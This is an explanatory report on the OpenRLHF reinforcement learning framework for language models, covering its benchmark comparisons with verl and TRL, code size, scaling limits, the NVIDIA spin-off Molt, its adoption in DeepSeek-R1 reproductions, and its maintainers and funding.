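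The same paper compares OpenRLHF with TRL. With GRPO, one pass through GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, took 1,657 seconds in OpenRLHF and 5,189 seconds in TRL, 3.1 times as long. Hu and colleagues call the TRL setup "optimized" and say that both systems had the same hardware and settings. They don't name the model, the GPUs or the version of TRL, or say whether TRL generated its responses with vLLM. If it didn't, that could account for much of the gap, so the ratio is a poor guide to the speed of a current TRL installation that uses vLLM.

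### Two opposite results against verl

verl's developers found verl several times as fast as OpenRLHF in 2024. A year later, OpenRLHF's developers found OpenRLHF faster than verl.

Sheng and colleagues used up to 128 A100 GPUs and Llama models from 7B to 70B. Their headline range of 1.53 to 20.57 times the throughput of earlier systems covers three algorithms and three rivals. For PPO alone, verl's advantage was:

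| Rival | Version | Average | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRLHF | 0.2.5 | 3.25 | 5.93 |
| DeepSpeed-Chat | 0.14.0 | 3.67 | 7.84 |
| NeMo-Aligner | 0.2.0 | 12.52 | 20.57 |

verl's largest speedup, 20.57 times, was over NeMo-Aligner. The tested version of NeMo-Aligner had no key–value cache and spent up to 81.2% of each iteration generating. The test did not use the faster generation option that NVIDIA released, which is based on its TensorRT-LLM library. verl's smallest speedup was over OpenRLHF. With 7B models on 128 GPUs, verl was 1.68 times as fast as OpenRLHF with PPO, 1.53 times with ReMax and 1.71 times with Safe-RLHF.

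verl is fast partly because of how it moves the actor between training and generation. Suppose eight GPUs hold two copies of the actor for training, each split into quarters, while generation runs best with four copies split into halves. Each GPU has a quarter of the model and needs a half. DeepSpeed-Chat, which stores an eighth on each GPU, gathers the whole model on every GPU, so each receives the other seven-eighths. verl groups the GPUs so that the half each one needs includes the quarter it already has, and each receives only the missing quarter. verl cut transfer time by up to 89.1% compared with OpenRLHF 0.2.5, which kept a second copy of the actor on other GPUs and had to send them every update.

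Sheng and colleagues also tested how the placement of models on GPUs affects speed, comparing several arrangements inside verl to keep the rest of the software constant. On 16 to 64 GPUs, putting all the models on the same GPUs was fastest. OpenRLHF's arrangement at the time, with each model on its own GPUs, was fastest only for 13B models on 128 GPUs. This agrees with their finding that OpenRLHF did better on large clusters than on small ones.

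Two of Sheng and colleagues' test conditions were unfavourable to OpenRLHF. They fixed every response at 1,024 tokens because some rivals might not support continuous batching. Continuous batching helps little when responses are equally long, so vLLM lost one of its main advantages over DeepSpeed-Chat's engine. That may be why OpenRLHF and DeepSpeed-Chat performed so similarly here, after differing by a factor of about two in Hu's test. Sheng and colleagues also turned off the offloading of optimizer data to CPU memory, which OpenRLHF's developers had used for every model size. Neither condition explains a threefold gap with verl, since verl also generated with vLLM and ran without offloading.

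The 2025 test is much smaller. Hu and colleagues ran OpenRLHF 0.8.5 and verl 0.4.0 on eight H200 GPUs, training models of 1.5B, 7B and 14B with DAPO, an extension of GRPO. They timed the average step for response limits of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens and reported average speedups of 1.22, 1.42 and 1.68, which they define as geometric means. Their own step times give lower averages. For the 14B model the calculation is

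(28.5/25.5 × 74.3/51.0 × 202.8/136.3 × 511.1/328.6)^(1/4) = (1.12 × 1.46 × 1.49 × 1.56)^(1/4) = 1.39

The other rows have the same problem:

| Model | 1K | 2K | 4K | 8K | Recalculated average | Stated average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 1.09 | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.19 | 1.15 | 1.22 |
| 7B | 1.08 | 1.56 | 1.12 | 1.03 | 1.18 | 1.42 |
| 14B | 1.12 | 1.46 | 1.49 | 1.56 | 1.39 | 1.68 |

The 14B figure of 1.68 can't be any kind of average of the speedups in its row, because it is higher than all of them. OpenRLHF was faster in all 12 settings, though sometimes by very little, and the geometric mean of the speedups is about 1.24. Hu and colleagues write that the lead grows with model size and response length. This holds for the 14B model, but for the 7B model the lead falls from 56% at 2,000 tokens to 3% at 8,000. They partly credit DAPO for the speedup, which can't be right if both frameworks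 ran DAPO with identical settings.

Both results can be true because the tests were very different. Between versions 0.2.5 and 0.8.5, OpenRLHF gained a hybrid engine, which removes the idle GPUs and the second set of machines that Sheng and colleagues had criticised. They also blamed ZeRO-3's heavy traffic between machines, which the 2025 test avoided because its eight GPUs fit in one machine. Their PPO runs had to place four equally large networks, whereas the 2025 test used DAPO, which has no critic. verl also seems to have run on FSDP in 2025, while in 2024 its developers used Megatron, the backend they built their weight-transfer method for. Overall, verl was clearly faster on multi-machine PPO in 2024 and OpenRLHF was modestly faster on single-machine RLVR in 2025, but neither test covers the current versions.

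Xibin Wu co-wrote both papers, *HybridFlow* as a ByteDance employee and OpenRLHF as second author. The verl team therefore had someone who knew OpenRLHF well, which makes it less likely that they set it up badly. Hu and colleagues also concede that OpenRLHF may not match the peak performance of industrial frameworks with dedicated engineering teams.

Each of these timings comes from the developers of one of the frameworks being tested. Red Hat's *async grpo open fast and performant* (2025) describes a more careful setup, which gave each library the same 1.5B model, data, reward function and 16 H100 GPUs, with settings chosen to suit it. But Red Hat was comparing its own Async-GRPO with TRL and verl, and did not test OpenRLHF.

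### Counting lines of code

OpenRLHF's developers also cite code size as evidence that it is simple and easier to maintain. In 2025 Hu and colleagues counted 8,523 lines of code for OpenRLHF, 19,071 for TRL, 32,325 for verl and 2,378 for DeepSpeed-Chat. DeepSpeed-Chat is by far the simplest by this measure, although they consider it weaker than OpenRLHF.

A small line count means a researcher can read the whole program, and it roughly indicates how much code might need checking after a change. But it excludes the code in the libraries OpenRLHF relies on. When OpenRLHF fails inside DeepSpeed, vLLM or Ray, the user has to deal with far more than 8,523 lines, and Hu and colleagues acknowledge that updates to those libraries can break OpenRLHF. The totals also reflect what each project covers. verl supports several training backends and generation engines, and TRL has trainers for many methods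 unrelated to reinforcement learning with generated responses.

A later count in *MOLT* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) addresses part of this problem by following the imports from each framework's reinforcement learning entry point and leaving out blank lines, comments and unrelated training code. The totals are about 7,200 lines for OpenRLHF, 25,000 for slime (a framework built on Megatron and SGLang) and 62,000 for verl. This makes verl almost nine times the size of OpenRLHF, compared with about four times in the earlier count. The size of actual changes is better evidence of how easy a framework is to modify, but the paper reports this only for Molt, NVIDIA's descendant of OpenRLHF, where adding a loss function called GSPO took 34 new lines in two files.

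### The limit of ZeRO-3

OpenRLHF stays small partly because ZeRO-3 can train a Hugging Face model without rewriting it. In the Molt paper, Hu and colleagues explain a limitation of this approach. ZeRO-3 divides a model's storage among GPUs, and each GPU processes different responses, but the GPUs can't split the computation within a layer or for a single long response.

This is most wasteful for mixture-of-experts models, which now include most of the largest open models. Each layer of such a model contains many sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion per token. Under ZeRO-3, every GPU still has to collect all the experts in each forward pass, about 1.3 terabytes of weights at two bytes per parameter. Using only a few experts per token saves arithmetic, but it doesn't reduce this traffic between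 GPUs. Hugging Face's conclusion that ZeRO-3 entirely cancels the benefit of sparsity is therefore fair only for the traffic.

Expert parallelism avoids the problem by keeping each expert on its own GPU and sending the tokens there, which moves much less data. verl and NeMo RL support it. The Molt paper lists OpenRLHF as having no tensor, expert or context parallelism. This conflicts with the 2025 OpenRLHF paper, which describes both automatic tensor parallelism and ring attention, a form of context parallelism. A limitation in DeepSpeed may explain the conflict over tensor parallelism, but not the one over ring attention. According to Navigara's *Ma, Guokai*, a log of one contributor's work, DeepSpeed blocked training with automatic tensor parallelism and ZeRO-3 together until August 2026. Neither paper lists OpenRLHF as having expert parallelism, the kind that the largest mixture-of-experts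 models depend on most.

### Molt

Hu and colleagues at NVIDIA built Molt from OpenRLHF to remove this limit without using Megatron. Megatron rebuilds every model from its own layers and stores the weights in its own layout, so each new model family needs code to convert its weights to and from that layout. Molt keeps Ray and vLLM but replaces DeepSpeed with NeMo AutoModel, an NVIDIA training library that loads Hugging Face weights directly and adds tensor, expert and context parallelism without changing the model code. Molt's reinforcement learning code has about 9,200 lines, some 2,000 more than OpenRLHF's.

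Molt also handles agents that rewrite their own history. It compares each new prompt with the tokens recorded so far. Molt extends the record if the prompt continues those tokens, and starts a new segment if the agent has replaced old turns with a summary. All segments from one task share its reward, so the turns before the rewrite are still used in training.

On 16 H100s with a 30B mixture-of-experts model, Molt generated and trained on 461 tokens per second per GPU, 92% of slime's 502. Over three runs, Molt's steps averaged 119.4 seconds and slime's 109.5, but slime's times had a standard deviation of 10.3 seconds, so the true gap could be close to zero or twice as large. In another test, with a 1.5B model, asynchronous training finished 12,000 updates in 68.55 hours, compared with 164.77 for synchronous training, with similar accuracy at the halfway point. Overlapping generation and training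 can at most double the speed, so the rest of the 2.40-fold gain must come from not waiting for the slowest responses. Hu and colleagues didn't time Molt against OpenRLHF, whose hybrid engine would be a stronger synchronous baseline than one that leaves half the GPUs idle.

Molt's learning results are strongest at medium scale. A 30B model trained to use Python tools improved from 46.38% to 66.36% on three maths benchmarks over about 1,400 asynchronous updates, and its accuracy held steady for the last 450. A computer-use agent's score rose from 50.97% to 56.16% on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks.

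There is less evidence at the largest scale. Molt trained the 753B GLM-5.2 on 256 GPUs for only 28 updates, and the reward stayed flat at about 0.56. The trainer and vLLM computed closely matching probabilities throughout, so the system works at that size, but the run was too short to show that the model learns. NVIDIA has trained models of up to 2.8 trillion parameters with NeMo AutoModel, but on fixed examples, without the generation step that reinforcement learning adds. This is still progress for training in plain PyTorch, because in 2025 NVIDIA found NeMo RL's PyTorch backend "infeasibly slow" as models approached hundreds of billions of parameters and turned to Megatron for them.

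## Who has used OpenRLHF for reasoning models, and who maintains it?

OpenRLHF's best-documented users are teams that tried to reproduce DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. DeepSeek also described R1-Zero, which it trained by applying reinforcement learning to a base model (one that has only learned to continue text) without first fine-tuning it on example answers. The rewards came from simple rule-based checks, such as whether the final answer was correct. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) explains that this was enough for the model to start writing long chains of reasoning and reflecting on its own work.

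DeepSeek had used a model with 671 billion parameters, and it was unclear whether smaller models would respond the same way to its training recipe. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (Jingcheng Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) says DeepSeek had also outlined its training pipeline only briefly. (Jingcheng Hu is not OpenRLHF's Jian Hu.) Anyone who wanted to test the recipe needed code that could generate long responses, check them and update a model across many GPUs. OpenRLHF had been public for 17 months by then and already combined vLLM with multi-GPU PPO, so users mainly needed to add the code to check responses.

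### Four kinds of adoption

OpenRLHF's developers list many adopters, but their connections to the project vary. Some teams ran or extended the code, while others forked it, which means they copied it and developed the copy as a separate project. Others used REINFORCE++, which other frameworks also offer, and the rest only credit OpenRLHF as an influence. For example, Tan, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *RL2*, thank OpenRLHF and verl for "their pioneering work", but RL2 stands for "Ray Less Reinforcement Learning", so their library leaves out Ray, the component OpenRLHF is built around.

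| Project | Relation to OpenRLHF | Who reports it |
|---|---|---|
| HKUST's small-model reproduction of R1 | Extended the code | The project's own developers |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | Built a new framework from the code | The project's own developers |
| *On the Emergence of Thinking in LLMs I* (MIT and Microsoft) | Ran the code | OpenRLHF |
| LMM-R1, MARTI, MM-Eureka | Forked or built on the code | OpenRLHF |
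| ProRL v2 (NVIDIA) | Used REINFORCE++-baseline | OpenRLHF |
| RL2 | Credits the design | The project's own developers |
| verl, ROLL, slime | Credit the design | OpenRLHF |

### HKUST's reproduction, and its move to verl

On 25 January 2025 a group at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST) published a small reproduction of R1. Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) had finished many of the experiments before R1 came out. They started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open base model specialised in maths, and trained it with PPO on 8,000 problems from the MATH dataset, with eight responses per problem. They checked each final answer with a rule. The training code, in the project's repository *simpleRL reason* (Zeng and colleagues, 2025), extends OpenRLHF.

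The model's average on five maths benchmarks rose from 30.2 to 48.8. Supervised fine-tuning on the same 8,000 problems instead lowered it to 26.5.

In March 2025 the group published a larger study of ten base models, using verl and GRPO. A later version of *simpleRL reason* describes the OpenRLHF and PPO code as "an old version". The group trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 8,000 maths problems in both studies, so the results can be roughly compared. The March averages are recalculated to cover only the five benchmarks the studies share.

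| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | AMC | Minerva Math | OlympiadBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, January | 16.7 | 52.4 | 52.5 | 12.9 | 16.4 | 30.2 |
| After PPO in OpenRLHF | 33.3 | 77.2 | 62.5 | 33.5 | 37.6 | 48.8 |
| Base model, March | 13.3 | 63.6 | 42.5 | 12.5 | 25.8 | 31.5 |
| After GRPO in verl | 40.0 | 80.2 | 70.0 | 37.5 | 39.0 | 53.3 |

The same untrained model scored about ten points differently on three of the five tests, so the individual scores depend heavily on how the group ran the tests. The averages are steadier, and both setups improved the model by about 20 points. The 4.5-point gap between the trained models is probably not meaningful. AIME has only 30 problems, and when Zeng and colleagues ran the March model on it 32 times, the average was 24.0, not 40.0, which would lower the March model's overall average to 50.1. The scores therefore give little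 reason to prefer one framework over the other, though OpenRLHF did lose an early and visible user when the group moved.

The March study also weakens the group's January report of an "aha moment", when the model began to reflect on its own answers after a few training steps. It found that self-reflection didn't become more frequent during training for most Qwen2.5 models, because the base models already did it. The clearest change was in Mistral-Small-24B, a model from another family, where checking and backtracking rose from almost none to about 50%.

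### Open-Reasoner-Zero

Open-Reasoner-Zero is the largest well-documented project built on OpenRLHF. Tsinghua University and the Chinese AI company StepFun developed it, and the paper, *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, appeared in the main track of NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine learning conference. Its developers wrote a new trainer that shares GPUs between generation and training, much like OpenRLHF's hybrid engine. StepFun's *Open Reasoner Zero 7B* (2025), the page for the smaller of the two main models, confirms that the framework is built on OpenRLHF, vLLM, DeepSpeed and Ray. The 2025 OpenRLHF paper understates this connection, listing Open-Reasoner-Zero only among frameworks that acknowledge OpenRLHF's influence.

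Jingcheng Hu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 base models of 7B and 32B on about 129,000 maths and reasoning problems. A response earned a reward of 1 if its answer matched the reference answer and 0 otherwise, with no extra reward for good formatting. Each training step used 64 responses to each of 128 problems, or 8,192 in total. After 1,100 steps, they selected about 13,000 problems that the 32B model had solved fewer than four times in 64 attempts, and trained the model on those for another 100 steps.

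DeepSeek had applied its own R1-Zero recipe to the same 32B base model, which gives a direct comparison:

| Benchmark | Open-Reasoner-Zero | DeepSeek's version |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 48.1 | 47.0 |
| MATH500 | 92.2 | 91.6 |
| GPQA Diamond | 55.5 | 55.0 |

Jingcheng Hu and colleagues beat DeepSeek by only a third of one problem on AIME and three problems in 500 on MATH500. They call their results superior, but it is safer to say that they matched DeepSeek, which is still a strong result for an openly released system. They also report using a tenth of DeepSeek's training steps, which doesn't necessarily mean a tenth of the computing power, because the computation in each step depends on the number and length of the responses it uses.

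They also tested individual settings and found that training was more stable with λ at 1, OpenRLHF's default, than at 0.95. The 7B model did better without a KL penalty. Its performance levelled off early when trained on MATH's 7,500 problems, but kept improving with larger datasets.

Open-Reasoner-Zero and HKUST's first study both used PPO with a critic, so their results support OpenRLHF as a base for reasoning research but are not evidence for REINFORCE++. Like REINFORCE++, Open-Reasoner-Zero standardises advantages over the whole batch, but it estimates those advantages with a critic.

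### Forks and users of the algorithm

Outsiders adapted OpenRLHF's code in two forks that added features it lacked. According to OpenRLHF, LMM-R1 (February 2025) was made to reproduce R1 on tasks that involve images as well as text, and MARTI (May 2025) trains several language models that work together. Hu and colleagues also name MM-Eureka, another project for images and text, as built on OpenRLHF. OpenRLHF itself didn't support vision-language models until April 2026, so researchers who needed images had to look outside the main project for 14 months after LMM-R1 appeared.

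OpenRLHF's developers say that NVIDIA's ProRL v2 used the REINFORCE++-baseline algorithm to train a 1.5B reasoning model over an unusually long run. They publish a script for this kind of training, but the script doesn't show that NVIDIA ran the original training in OpenRLHF. In the project's news list, the developers also cite Logic-RL, PRIME, ScaleRL and Magistral as support for REINFORCE++ or a similar method, not as users of the library.

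According to the project, Carnegie Mellon University's advanced natural language processing course used OpenRLHF as its example RLHF framework in spring 2025.

### The list of companies

The developers also list many organizations as users, including Google, ByteDance, NVIDIA, Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu, Meituan, China Telecom, Vivo, the Allen Institute for AI and the Jülich Supercomputing Centre. These lists don't show whether an organization used OpenRLHF to train a product or one employee just tried it.

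The lists also change. Google came first in a README (a project's introductory page) that Hu and colleagues published earlier in 2026, but it is missing from the README for version 0.11.2. The November 2025 paper lists NVIDIA, which is in neither README. It also lists HKUST, eight months after the group behind the R1 reproduction published its work with verl.

At least five of the listed organisations have their own reinforcement learning libraries, according to Hugging Face's survey: ByteDance has verl, NVIDIA has NeMo RL, Alibaba has ROLL, Google has Tunix and Allen AI has open-instruct. OpenRLHF is therefore unlikely to be the standard choice at any of these five, but the lists could still be right, because large organisations often use several tools.

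### Releases

The project was first called OpenLLMAI and took its current name on GitHub in July 2024. The developers say they referred to the code of DeepSpeed-Chat and ColossalChat, two early RLHF systems, when designing the first versions.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| August 2023 | First public release |
| December 2024 | REINFORCE++ |
| April 2025 | Code reorganised around one central process |
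| May 2025 | Version 0.8.0: asynchronous training, including for agents |
| April 2026 | Version 0.10: vision-language models |
| September 2026 | FlashREINFORCE |
| October 2026 | Version 0.11.2 |

Version 0.10 handles images in the environment's feedback as well as in prompts, so an agent that operates a computer can receive a new screenshot after each action.

### Who builds it

Jian Hu leads the development, according to the OpenRLHF team's post on the vLLM blog. In the 2025 paper, Hu and colleagues divide the work into 17 areas and list who contributed to each. The main technical ones are:

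| Part | Contributors |
|---|---|
| Ray | Jian Hu, Xibin Wu, Songlin Jiang |
| vLLM | Jian Hu, Xibin Wu, Songlin Jiang, Kaichao You (vLLM team) |
| DeepSpeed and Transformers | Jian Hu, Xibin Wu, Songlin Jiang, Bin Chen, Yiming Liu |
| Ring attention | Zilin Zhu (Zhipu), Zhibo Zhou (Vivo), GitHub user gzpan, Jian Hu |
| Central controller, PPO and dynamic sampling | Jian Hu |
| GRPO | Jason Klein Liu |
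| KL penalty | Yiming Liu, Jason Klein Liu |
| Asynchronous training of agents | Haotian Xu, Jian Hu |
| Dynamic batching | Hao Chen |

Hu is named in 11 of the 17 areas and is the only person named in five of them, including the PPO code and the documentation. The project would probably slow down a lot if Hu stopped working on it.

The 2025 paper lists a personal email address for Hu and no employer. Hu did the 2026 work on Molt at NVIDIA, so NVIDIA is the most likely current affiliation, though OpenRLHF's own pages don't confirm it. If ProRL v2 also came from NVIDIA, it may not be an independent endorsement of Hu's algorithm.

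### Funding and dependencies

In 2025 Hu and colleagues described OpenRLHF as a community project "without dedicated economic support" and warned that it might add new features later than well-funded rivals. The project accepts donations through the fundraising platform Open Collective, and the company Netmind.AI provided GPUs for developing ring attention. Several contributors work for companies, so their employers may be paying for some of the work.

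The lack of funding matters more because OpenRLHF depends on software that other teams control and change quickly. The recommended version of vLLM rose from 0.19.1 in a README from earlier in 2026 to 0.29.0 in the README for OpenRLHF 0.11.2. The maintainers have to keep up with such changes, and a missing feature in one of these libraries can limit OpenRLHF, as DeepSpeed's former limits on tensor parallelism did. The current README also promotes Molt as a backend "more powerful than DeepSpeed" for models with hundreds of billions of parameters, so users with very large models may move to Molt even if OpenRLHF continues to support smaller ones.

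### Its standing in 2026

verl is the most popular of the newer frameworks by at least one measure. In March 2026 it had 19,673 stars on GitHub, which users give to projects they like or want to follow. That was more than twice as many as any other library in Hugging Face's survey of 16. Stars measure attention more than use, but a large following usually brings more bug reports and more outside contributions.

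Hugging Face's survey doesn't include OpenRLHF. Hugging Face says it chose libraries "built from the ground up around asynchronous training", and OpenRLHF added asynchronous training 21 months after its first release. That rule would exclude OpenRLHF, but Hugging Face didn't apply it strictly, since the survey includes ART, which it describes as synchronous. When a reader asked why OpenRLHF was missing, one of the survey's writers called the selection an initial pass and invited the reader to add it. The omission is therefore not a judgement on OpenRLHF's quality, although it suggests that the library wasn't among the first Hugging Face's team thought of. The survey does mention REINFORCE++, alongside GRPO, as one of the critic-free methods the field is converging on.
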